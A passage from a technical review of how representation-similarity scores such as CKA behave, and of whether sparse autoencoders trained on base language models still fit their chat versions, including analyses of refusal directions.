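| Pretraining seed, layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed, deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Trick sentences with shared words | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Both seeds | Stress test with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
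| Both seeds | Stress test with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes distance never comes last, which is the main argument for it. Its average of 0.580 is only slightly higher than CKA's 0.557 and projection-weighted CCA's 0.544.

The row on fine-tuning seeds is the most relevant to model diffing. It uses 100 copies of one BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the seed. The copies do about equally well on ordinary test sentences. On trick pairs, where the second sentence reuses the words of the first but doesn't follow from it, their accuracy ranges from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed the scores on ordinary sentences only, yet the scores had correlations of around 0.5 with the accuracy gap on the trick pairs. So activations on ordinary inputs can carry some information about behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried. The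 result also weakens the yardstick from the deletion test, since some differences between seeds evidently do matter. In the stress tests, none of the scores predicted much, possibly because the networks' accuracies varied less.

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, built a much larger benchmark of this kind, with six tests, 24 scores and 14 network architectures. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, describes ten seeds per architecture on seven datasets of images, text and graphs. For the 45 possible pairs of ten networks, the benchmark correlates each score with how much the two networks differ in accuracy, how often they disagree, or how far apart their output probabilities are. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, no score was consistently better than the rest. Procrustes distance is a sensible default, but nobody has found a score that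 is best for every purpose.

### What one outlier can do

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, did the reverse of the deletion test by changing CKA while leaving the network's function alone. Klabunde and colleagues describe the most extreme case, which starts with two identical copies of a representation, whose CKA is 1. Moving the activation of a single input in one copy lowers CKA to almost zero, although the classes remain as easy to separate as before. Davari and colleagues also altered several layers of a network to produce CKA values they had chosen in advance, which hardly affected what the network did.

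The mechanism is easiest to see in the Gram matrix. Let $n$ activations have a typical length $s$ after centering, and define the effective number of directions as

$$r = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the main directions. If 100 directions are equally strong, $r$ is 100; if one holds nearly all the variance, $r$ is close to 1. The Gram matrix $K$ then has a Frobenius norm of about $ns^2/\sqrt{r}$. Now move one activation by a distance $t$ along a direction that the others don't use. The new Gram matrix is

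$$L = K + t^2\, e e^\top,$$

where $e$ is close to 1 for the input that moved and close to 0 for all others. The extra term is practically a single entry of size $t^2$. Once $t^2$ is much larger than the norm of $K$, CKA is comparing the whole of $K$ with that one entry.

For $n=1{,}000$ and $r=100$, the norm of $K$ is $100s^2$. Moving one point by ten times the typical length gives a CKA of 0.71, and moving it by thirty times gives 0.12. As the distance grows, CKA approaches $\sqrt{r}/n$, or 0.01. Moving a random tenth of the inputs together by only about $s$ also lowers CKA to 0.71. A linear classifier may give the same answers throughout, because its output depends on which side of a boundary each activation lies, and a point can move any distance away from the boundary without changing sides.

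Outliers can also make two models look more alike than they are. If the base model and the chat model both have one very large activation on the same input, the same entry dominates both Gram matrices, and CKA is close to 1 whatever training did to the other inputs. Recomputing the score without the few largest activations takes little compute and shows whether this has happened.

In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) repeated the outlier test on more scores. They ran it on 1,000 random points in 50 dimensions and on 10,000 activations from an image classifier, moving 2% of the points in random directions by increasing distances. The score should ideally stay near 1, because the other 98% hadn't moved. CKA and two scores based on nearest neighbours fell almost to zero, while SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA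 fell less.

The failure of the neighbour scores is surprising, because 2% of strays should spoil only a few places on each input's list. Soares and colleagues attribute the failure to measuring closeness by dot product. A very long vector has a large dot product with about half of the others, however far away it lies, so it appears on all their lists. Choosing neighbours by plain distance would avoid this particular fault.

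They propose keeping only the order of the distances. For three inputs A, B and C, two models agree if both place A nearer to B or both place it nearer to C. The Triplet Similarity Index is the share of triplets on which the models agree. A companion index compares the distance within one pair of inputs to the distance within a separate pair. On either index, two unrelated representations score about 0.5, whatever $n$ and $d$ are, and a score of 0.8 means the models agree on 80% of the comparisons.

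If 2% of the points move, about $0.98^3$ or 94% of the triplets contain none of them, so the triplet index can't fall below about 0.94. This makes the index robust when the 2% are noise, but also insensitive to rare changes that matter. If dangerous prompts made up 2% of the sample and safety training completely rearranged their activations, the index would still be at least about 0.94. A researcher interested in rare inputs therefore has to score them separately.

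### Too few inputs

CKA is biased upward when there are few inputs, by about $d/(d+n)$ for random noise. A short derivation of this bias also shows how to remove it. Let $X$ and $Y$ be independent noise matrices with $n$ rows, $d$ columns and entries of variance 1.

1. Each diagonal entry $K_{ii}$ is the squared length of a vector, which is about $d$. Each off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two unrelated vectors. It averages zero and has a typical size of $\sqrt{d}$.
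2. Apart from a constant, $\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)$ is the sum of all products $K_{ij}L_{ij}$. The $n$ diagonal products are all positive and about $d^2$ each. The off-diagonal products have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a total of about $nd^2$.
3. In $\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)$ the off-diagonal entries are squared, so they can't cancel. They contribute another $n^2 d$, for a total of $nd^2 + n^2d$.
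4. CKA is the ratio, $nd^2/(nd^2+n^2d) = d/(d+n)$.

All of the apparent similarity comes from the diagonal, where each input is paired with itself. An input resembles itself in both models whether or not the models are alike.

In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested CKA on unrelated random representations because other researchers use it to detect stolen language models, often with very few prompts. With 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions, two such representations had a CKA of 0.976, as the formula predicts.

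The remedy is to set the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero. This upsets the centering, and two further terms repair it:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde L\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf{1}\right].$$

Here $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero. Debiased CKA is CKA computed with this estimator instead of the usual one. It can fall slightly below zero, as expected of an unbiased estimate when the true value is zero. In the simulation by Tang and colleagues, CKA was 0.976 with the usual estimator and 0.001 with this one.

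In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. They then shuffled the recordings so that each picture was matched with the brain's response to a different picture. With ordinary CKA, the correct pairing scored only slightly higher than the shuffled one for brain scans, and the same for magnetic recordings. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and for the correctly paired magnetic recordings, and slightly positive for the correctly paired scans. Because of the bias, someone who computed only ordinary CKA could have reported a good match between network and brain where none was measurable.

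For real activations, the effective number of directions $r$ replaces $d$ in the derivation, so a debiased score of $c$ corresponds to an ordinary score of roughly $(nc+r)/(n+r)$. Tang and colleagues compared activations at the last token of layer 18 in the base and instruct versions of seven open models, using 200 questions as inputs. Debiasing lowered the average score between a base model and its own instruct version from 0.843 to 0.801, and between unrelated models from 0.718 to 0.646. Both drops fit the formula if $r$ is about 50. This estimate is crude because it uses averages over quite different models, but it suggests that a few hundred prompts inflate the score for real language models by several hundredths rather than all the way to 1.

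After the correction, unrelated models still average 0.646, and their range of scores overlaps with that of related models. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B is more similar to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.685, than to its own instruct version, at 0.674. Tang and colleagues count the two base models as unrelated because neither derives from the other, but one developer trained both, possibly on overlapping data. Architecture explains only part of the similarity. When Tang and colleagues reset the seven base models to random weights, the average similarity across layers fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Models that learn from similar text seem to arrange questions in similar ways, so a debiased CKA of 0.8 between a base model and its chat version is less impressive than it sounds.

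### Shuffling as a general correction

Debiasing is specific to CKA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn the shuffled control into a correction for any score. They shuffle the rows of $Y$ many times (200 in their experiments), compute the score each time, and take as the threshold $\tau$ the value that only 5% of shuffles exceed. For a score with a maximum of 1, the calibrated version is

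$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right).$$

Perfect similarity stays at 1, and anything that chance could easily produce becomes 0.

The method also corrects for choosing the best match among many pairs of layers, which debiasing does not. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare all of them and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be well above the average. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to all layers of one model, search for the best match again, and calibrate the score against the distribution of those maxima. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum isn't enough, because in their simulations with pure noise that score still rose with the number of layers.

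They applied the correction to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that the representations of different networks converge as the networks become more capable, even between image models and text models. With 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, they first reproduced the trend. Linear CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability, and Procrustes distance at 0.89. After the correction, these correlations fell to 0.45 and 0.39, while those for scores based on shared nearest neighbours stayed at around 0.85. The representations of larger models seem to be more alike in which inputs are close to each other, but there is little evidence that they are more alike in overall geometry.

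This is consistent with the collapse of the neighbour scores in the outlier test. With ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, chance agreement is about 1% however wide the model is, so width can hardly inflate the scores. Outliers are a separate problem, which shuffling doesn't fix.

A base model and its descendant are obviously related, so any reasonable score will beat the shuffled threshold. It is less clear how far below 1 the score would fall if training had changed nothing of interest. The deletion test uses differences between pretraining seeds as its baseline, but that baseline is too lenient here, because two networks trained separately from scratch can differ far more than a parent and its descendant. Two runs of the same fine-tuning with different seeds make a fairer comparison. A fine-tuning of similar length on harmless text also works if the goal is to isolate the effect of safety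 data.

### Similar scores, different damage

Even a well-estimated score may be a poor guide to behaviour. Tonmoy (2026), in *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, tried to hold the amount of change fixed while varying the kind of training. The main model studied was E5, an embedding model that turns texts into vectors for search, not a chat model. According to the abstract, two fine-tuned versions of E5 each had a CKA of about 0.83 with the original. One was trained further on matching queries to passages and kept its search quality. The other was trained to guess hidden words in the same passages, and its search quality fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. The paper is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

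The full results are less clear. They cover two search benchmarks, MS MARCO (web queries) and NFCorpus (medical texts). An appendix reports CKA recomputed with NFCorpus passages as the inputs.

| Change to E5 | CKA on MS MARCO | Search quality, MS MARCO | CKA on NFCorpus | Search quality, NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query matching, small add-on weights | 0.884 | −2.1 | 0.908 | −1.4 |
| Query matching, all weights | 0.854 | −2.8 | 0.893 | −1.6 |
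| Random noise in the weights | 0.880 | −1.3 | 0.864 | −6.6 |
| Hidden words, Wikipedia | 0.820 | −9.7 | 0.768 | −11.8 |
| Hidden words, MS MARCO passages | 0.807 | −10.2 | 0.738 | −12.7 |

The match is loose, with a CKA of 0.884 for the harmless fine-tuning and 0.807 for the damaging one. Tonmoy calls the mismatch conservative, but it favours the claim, since the more damaged model had also changed more. The NFCorpus columns are even harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that these scores don't predict function. When the inputs come from the task in question, CKA ranks all five versions in the exact order of their damage, though it doesn't predict the amount. A drop from 0.908 to 0.893 goes with a loss of 0.2 points, and a further drop to 0.864 goes with a loss of 5 points.

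The paper's results on BERT are better evidence for its thesis. More training on guessing hidden words, the task BERT originally learned from, preserved 84% of each text's nearest neighbours and improved search on NFCorpus by 1.2 points. Training on query matching preserved only 32% but improved search by 16 points. A low similarity score shows that training changed the representation, but not whether the model got better or worse.

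The same preprint suggests that the known answers can themselves be unreliable. On identical E5 activations, a probe with 2,000 training examples and a fixed setting reached 63.5% accuracy at sorting banking queries, while one with 10,000 examples and a tuned setting reached 92%. During fine-tuning, the weaker probe's accuracy rose to about 78%, while the stronger probe's stayed at around 93%. Anyone relying on the weaker probe would have credited fine-tuning with an improvement that hadn't happened. Several of the tests by Ding and colleagues treat probing accuracy as the known answer, so the correlations they report are only as reliable as the probes.

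CKA also depends on the inputs for models other than E5. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) computed CKA for all pairs among 64 vision models on 23 sets of images. The pairs that were most similar on one dataset tended to be most similar on another, with an average correlation of 0.756, but the CKA values changed, most of all for pairs with moderate similarity. The relationship between similarity and accuracy also varied by dataset. On narrow datasets, such as one containing only flowers, models with similar representations had similar accuracy, but on ImageNet, a broad collection of everyday objects, many pairs of models did well despite having dissimilar representations.

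### What a usable measurement reports

Interpreting a similarity score for a model pair requires knowing the estimator (ordinary or debiased), the number of inputs and dimensions, the inputs themselves, and the token and layer the activations came from. It also requires two reference scores, one for shuffled or unrelated representations and one for two training runs that differ only in their random seed.

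By this standard, the average of 0.801 that Tang and colleagues found between base models and their instruct versions is better documented than most. It is debiased linear CKA, measured on 200 questions from a named benchmark at the last token of layer 18, and unrelated models average 0.646. But there is no seed-to-seed value, so we can't tell how much of the 0.199 difference from 1 reflects what the models learned from chat data and how much would appear between any two runs of the same tuning. Developers usually release one chat model per base model, so somebody would have to repeat the tuning to find out.

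## Base and fine-tuned pairs: does the old dictionary still fit?

Researchers compared language models with their fine-tuned versions before today's chat models existed. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) examined BERT before and after fine-tuning, using probes and a similarity score that, like CKA, compares pairs of inputs. Fine-tuning mainly changed the top layers, and the probes could still find the grammatical information BERT learned in pretraining. The extent of the change depended on the task. Learning to parse sentences changed most of the network, much more than learning to answer questions about a passage did.

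Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, computed CKA between the layers of fine-tuned models related to BERT. The lower layers resembled one another and so did the upper ones, but the two groups had little in common. Removing the top few layers didn't hurt accuracy, so those layers seem to contribute little to the task.

Scores like these can show which layers changed, but not which concepts. A sparse autoencoder trained on the base model allows a finer comparison. Its dictionary lists thousands of candidate concepts, and we can check whether they still describe the tuned model.

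### The transfer test

The test runs the chat model on some text and passes its activations at one layer through the base model's SAE. If the dictionary still fits, the SAE's copies $\hat h$ will be close to the activations $h$. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A perfect copy scores 0 and always guessing the average scores 1. Some papers report the variance explained, which is $1-\mathrm{FVU}$.

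Some errors in the copy may not affect the model's predictions, so researchers also replace $h$ with $\hat h$ and run the chat model's later layers on it. They then measure how much the next-token loss rises. This loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A rise of 0.1 means the model gives the right token about 10% less probability.

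The same result often appears as the share of loss recovered,

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting all the activations at that layer to zero. Zeroing a whole layer is so destructive that even a mediocre SAE scores above 95%. The plain rise in loss is more informative.

Unlike CKA, this test would detect a rotation of the residual stream, because the SAE's directions are fixed in the base model's coordinates. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred SAEs between models of different sizes using an affine map (a matrix and a constant shift) between the two residual streams. When a base model's SAE works on the chat model without such a map, the two models must share most of their coordinates.

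### Pairs that fit and pairs that don't

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on the middle layer of Mistral-7B and another on the same layer of its Instruct version, then tried each SAE on both models. All the text came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web pages, books and papers.

| SAE trained on | Activations from | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Rise in loss |
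|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 68.1% | 0.12 |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 52.6% | 0.28 |

Judged by loss, the base SAE works almost as well on the chat model as the chat model's own SAE, but it uses 126 active latents per token instead of 101, and using more latents usually improves reconstruction. The chat SAE does clearly worse on the base model, at 0.28, perhaps partly because it activates only 72 latents per token there. Even in this worst case, loss recovered is 96.8%.

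They also tested both SAEs on answers that the chat model had written to about 50 instructions. The base SAE raised the loss by 0.33 and the chat SAE by 0.30, so the two were again close. But the loss without an SAE was only 0.16, so both SAEs roughly tripled it.

In these pairs, the base SAE fits the chat model only after Kissane and colleagues left out a small number of huge activations, mostly at the marker that opens a text and at newlines. These account for less than 1% of tokens, but including them lowers the variance explained by the base SAE on the chat model from 60.9% to 32.2%. Training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens of chat-model activations raised the variance explained to 65.4% with all activations included, whereas training the chat SAE from scratch took 800 million tokens.

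A small Qwen model from Alibaba gave similar results to Mistral, but Google's Gemma v1 2B failed the test. Kissane and colleagues attribute this failure to the unusually large difference between the weights of its base and chat versions.

Mencattini, Kutsyk and Florea (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, repeated the test on models tuned for mathematics and programming. On a maths version of Mistral-7B, the base SAE raised the loss by 0.16, compared with 0.15 on the base model, although the variance it explained fell from 68% to 58%. On a Python version of Gemma v1 2B, the base SAE raised the loss by 4.21, compared with 0.51 on the base model, and its squared error was 11 times that of always predicting the average activation. This difference is consistent with how much tuning changed each model's activations. The mean cosine similarity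 between base and tuned activations was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma.

They also correlated each latent's activation in the base model with its activation in the tuned model on the same tokens. The average correlation was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma, though about a tenth of Gemma's latents had correlations above 0.8. All these tests used ordinary text from the SAEs' training data, so they don't show how the maths model represents maths problems. The Gemma failure also isn't independent of the earlier one, because the Python version is derived from the same Gemma chat model.

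Transfer worked again in the next generation, Gemma 2, where the dictionary fit the chat model about as well as the base model, but it fit both poorly. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, found that an SAE trained on the base model added 0.863 to the loss of the 2-billion-parameter base model on web text and 0.886 to that of its chat version. A rise of 0.86 leaves the right token with only about 42% of its former probability.

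### Old concepts with new weights

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) released hundreds of SAEs for Gemma 2, including a few trained on the chat version of the 9-billion-parameter model. They had the chat model write 1,024 answers, then reconstructed its activations with SAEs trained on the base model and with SAEs trained on the chat model. The base SAEs raised the loss almost as little as the chat SAEs did, but the two differed more in how much variance they left unexplained.

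They speculate that fine-tuning mostly reweights features the base model already had, and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. The base SAE would miss the new features, which would raise the unexplained variance but barely affect the loss. This hypothesis fits the data, but other explanations would too. For example, the same gap would appear without any new features if the base SAE reconstructed some old features less accurately on chat text and those features had little effect on next-token prediction.

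A more serious problem is that the chat SAEs used for comparison had little chance to learn concepts that appear mainly in conversations. Lieberum and colleagues trained theirs on pretraining documents wrapped in chat formatting, and Kissane and colleagues trained theirs on the Pile. A base SAE can therefore match these chat SAEs simply because both lack the same concepts.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), a follow-up by members of the team behind the Mistral test, compares two SAEs trained on the activations of one small Qwen chat model, differing only in their training text. The SAE trained on the Pile could not rebuild the refusal direction from a few interpretable latents, but training on chat data largely solved this. An SAE can therefore miss refusal in a model that refuses, so the absence of a refusal latent from a base model's SAE is weak evidence that the base model lacks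 the concept.

A better test compares the base SAE with one adapted to conversations. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) further trained Gemma Scope SAEs for five middle layers of Gemma 2 2B on a large collection of real chats. The base and adapted SAEs performed similarly on web text. On the chat model's own answers, the base SAEs raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.18 and the adapted ones by only 0.02 to 0.04. Yeo and colleagues don't consider the difference consequential for their purposes, and the base SAEs still recovered 98 or 99% of the loss, against 100% for the adapted ones, but they raised the loss four to seven times as much.

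The base SAE rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction with a cosine of 0.86 to the original, and the adapted SAE with a cosine of 0.98. The squared cosine is the share of squared length that lies along the original direction, so the base SAE misses 26% and the adapted SAE 4%. Most of the refusal direction can therefore be built from the base SAE's features, which favours reweighting. The missing 26% might be something that tuning added, or something the base model also has but that its SAE, trained on pretraining text, never learned.

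### How much of the misfit comes from the model?

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the text from the effect of fine-tuning. They trained SAEs at three depths in each of six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They then applied the SAEs to the base model on web text, the base model on chats, and the chat model on the same chats.

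Moving from web text to chats while keeping the same model raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points. Replacing the base model with the chat model added another 2 to 3 points. Roughly two thirds of the increase would therefore have appeared without fine-tuning, and a study that changes model and text together will greatly overstate the effect of tuning. The Qwen models showed little misfit in any setting, perhaps because Alibaba's pretraining data already contained many conversations. If that's right, Qwen's base model had already learned some of what other models learn from chat tuning.

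The 2 to 3 points are the best available estimate of how much of the chat model's variance falls outside the base dictionary because of tuning. But a dictionary can fit both models well even when they use different entries for the same token. Galichin and colleagues argue that the old features remain after tuning but activate in different contexts or with different strengths, which they call feature drift.

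To test this, they ran base and chat models on identical web text and picked out the tokens whose two activations had a cosine below 0.9. In the typical model these made up 13% of tokens in the early layers, 17% in the middle and 13% in the late ones, so here the BERT-era pattern of change concentrated at the top did not recur. On those tokens they computed

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\|h_{\text{chat}} - \hat h_{\text{chat}}\|^2}{\|h_{\text{chat}} - h_{\text{base}}\|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|},$$

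where both averages run over tokens and $F$ is the set of latents active on a token. The explained ratio (ER) was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE's copy was closer to the chat activation than the base model's activation was. The intersection ratio (IR) was between 0.1 and 0.5. Since each SAE keeps 100 latents per token, the two models shared somewhere between 18 and 67 of them.

The explained ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because selecting tokens by cosine can force it below 1. When two vectors have a cosine below 0.9, the squared distance between them is at least $1-0.9^2$, or 19%, of the squared length of either one. Any SAE whose squared error is smaller than that must score below 1 on the selected tokens, however tuning changed the activations. The intersection ratio is more interesting but has no baseline. The two models may share 40 latents on a token, but we don't know how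 many would stay active if the base activation were moved the same distance in a random direction.

Their study of refusal provides stronger evidence because it includes interventions. On Gemma 2 2B, they selected the 64 latents of the base SAE whose activation in the chat model rose most on harmful prompts. They then fitted a positively weighted sum of these latents to the chat model's refusal direction. They did the same with the 64 latents whose activation rose most in the base model.

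| Latents selected in | Cosine with refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful prompts after removing the fitted direction | Refusals of harmless prompts after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Removing the direction fitted from the chat model's latents stopped the model from refusing about as effectively as removing the true refusal direction. All 64 latents came from the base dictionary, so the chat model seems to refuse at least partly by using directions that the base model already used for something. Both cosines are well above chance. The best fit to an arbitrary direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions from 64 random latents would typically have a cosine of about 0.17.

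Only five latents appeared in both sets of 64, which Galichin and colleagues take as a sign that tuning led the model to use different features for the task. But they read the chat model's activations at the last token of its chat template and the base model's at a plain newline after the instruction, so some latents may differ because the tokens differ. It would help to give the chat model the base model's format and count the overlap again.

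A cosine of 0.51 also leaves 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. This doesn't contradict the 0.86 that Yeo and colleagues found, because a fit restricted to 64 latents chosen in advance is a harder test. The experiment establishes that directions already in the base model are enough to control refusal. Tuning may also have created new ones, but a dictionary learned from the base model can't show whether it did.

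### Stable activations, unstable codes

Another preprint seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and, every 400 examples, compared its activations and their SAE codes with those from before training. The experiment started with Google's instruction-tuned version rather than a pretrained base model, and the SAEs came from that version too. It therefore shows what further tuning does to a chat model.

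These are the cosines after 2,000 examples of the three larger tasks, with the activations first and the codes of the widest SAE second:

| Training data | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| School maths problems | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |

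The activations appear to have barely changed direction, but the codes have changed a great deal. Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a substantial drift in meaning.

The activations are less stable than a cosine of 0.96 suggests. Two vectors of equal length with cosine $c$ differ by $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ times that length, which is 28% for $c=0.96$. A change of that size is easily large enough that individual concepts could appear or vanish.

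The cosine may also be high because of something all activations share. Suppose that a constant vector, the same for every token before and after training, accounts for a share $m$ of the squared length. Then the average cosine is approximately

$$c = m + (1-m)\,c_u,$$

where $c_u$ is the cosine of the parts that vary from token to token. With $m=0.9$, a cosine of 0.96 means that $c_u$ is only 0.60, and 0.98 means 0.80. The SAE's bias terms can absorb the constant vector, so its codes mostly reflect the varying part. Nobody has reported $m$ for this layer, but residual streams often have a large constant component, and this alone could explain much of the gap. Subtracting the average activation before computing the cosine would settle the matter.

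Sparsity thresholds widen the gap further. In these SAEs, a latent is active only if its input exceeds a learned threshold, and otherwise its entry in the code is zero. If the threshold is 1, an input that falls from 1.05 to 0.95 changes the entry from 1.05 to 0. If a code has 50 active latents of similar strength, and small shifts push 15 of them below their thresholds and 15 others above, the cosine between the old and new codes is about $35/50$, or 0.70.

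The cosine of two codes also treats every pair of latents as unrelated. A wide dictionary contains many near-duplicate latents, whose directions might have a cosine of 0.9. When activity moves from one latent to its near-duplicate, the decoded activation barely changes direction, but the cosine for that part of the code falls to 0. Comparing the decoded sums $W_{\text{dec}}z$ and $W_{\text{dec}}z'$ instead of the codes $z$ and $z'$ would remove this effect.

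If a concept that accounts for 1% of an activation's squared length disappears, the cosine similarity between the two models' activations falls by only about 0.005. In the code, the concept may be one of a few dozen active latents, so losing it lowers the similarity between the codes by more. The reason to use an SAE is that comparing codes can detect real changes like this one, which are hard to see by comparing activations.

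### Could the divergence be an artefact?

The SAE was frozen and the texts were the same before and after training, so the codes diverged only because the activations changed. But the fall from 1 to 0.56 may be due more to how sensitive the codes are than to how much meaning changed.

The timing gives a clue. On the refusal data, 80% of the total change in the layer 22 cosine had happened after the first 400 examples, and so had 81% of the change in the codes. For the maths problems, the shares were 78% and 71%. If fine-tuning were rewriting concepts while leaving the activations mostly alone, the two measures could have followed quite different courses. That they move together suggests that the codes largely magnify the same change. (On the sentence task, the shares were 73% and 59%, so the agreement isn't perfect.)

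The missing control would be easy to run. It would add a random vector to each token's original activation, of the same length as the change that training made, and encode the result. If the resulting codes also have a cosine of about 0.7 with the original codes, then the fall in cosine reflects only the distance moved. If the cosine stays near 1, training must have pushed the activations in directions to which the dictionary is especially sensitive. The outcome is hard to guess, because a random vector spreads over all 1,152 dimensions and shifts each latent's input very little, but the dictionary has 262,144 latents, and many may be close enough to their thresholds for a small shift to turn them on or off.

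A stricter control would add the change that training made to a different token's representation. This keeps the size and favoured directions of the change but removes its relation to the token's meaning. Galichin and colleagues have no baseline for their overlap of active latents, and the same two controls would supply one.

Chopra repeated the comparison with dictionaries of three widths and found the same pattern, so it isn't specific to the widest one. But all three dictionaries share one training recipe. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* points out that an SAE's latents depend on its training text as well as its random seed. A finding about one latent is more trustworthy if it also holds for an SAE trained from another seed.

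Latents can also be unreliable within a single model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested Gemma 2 SAE latents that detect whether a question is answerable, and found that those that worked on one kind of question transferred inconsistently to others. If a latent labelled "refusal" starts activating on new inputs after tuning, the concept may have spread to those inputs, or the label may have been too narrow from the start.

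The preprint's claim that safety training changes early layers more than other kinds of tuning do calls for similar caution. The evidence is a count of latents that switched on or off. The refusal data had 30 in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22, while the other tasks had at least as many in layer 22 as in layer 7. But the method takes the ten most affected latents for each direction of change that passes a statistical cutoff, so these counts mean that three directions passed in layer 7 and one in layer 22. Both the activations and the codes show that refusal training changed layer 22 much more than layer 7, as the other tasks did.

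### What a good fit rules out

When an SAE trained on the base model reconstructs the chat model's activations well, fine-tuning can't have rotated the whole space or replaced most of the strong directions. How much we can infer about any one concept depends on the kind of change.

If fine-tuning keeps a concept's direction but changes which inputs activate it, the base model's SAE may still fit perfectly, in which case the quality of the fit won't show the change. The frozen SAE is still useful for finding it, because we can run both models on the same text and compare each latent's activations. The evidence for reweighting and feature drift, which are both changes of this kind, comes from such comparisons.

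An SAE at one layer doesn't show changes in how later layers respond. The loss after substituting the SAE's reconstruction does depend on the later layers, but the chat model uses the same later layers with and without the SAE, so the rise in loss doesn't show whether they differ from the base model's. To find out, one still has to add the same vector to both models, as Du and colleagues did with the refusal direction.

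The rise in loss is also an average over tokens, while a refusal may depend on just one or two. Suppose that a reconstruction loses the signal to refuse, and the loss on the first token of a 256-token answer rises by 5. The probability of the correct first token falls to less than a hundredth of what it was, and the model will probably comply. Yet the average loss rises by only 0.02, the same as with the adapted SAEs of Yeo and colleagues. Testing whether the model still refuses with the reconstruction in place would catch this failure.

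A good fit is stronger evidence against moved or added concepts than against other changes, but only when those concepts carry a lot of variance. If refusal accounts for 0.5% of the variance and its direction moves somewhere the dictionary doesn't cover at all, the unexplained variance rises by half a percentage point. The base SAE for Mistral already leaves 39% of the chat model's variance unexplained. Even the 2 to 3 points that Galichin and colleagues attribute to the change of model could contain four to six new or moved concepts of that size. A base dictionary has no entries for such concepts, so they end up in the reconstruction error, mixed with everything else the SAE failed to learn.

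## Crosscoders: one dictionary for two models

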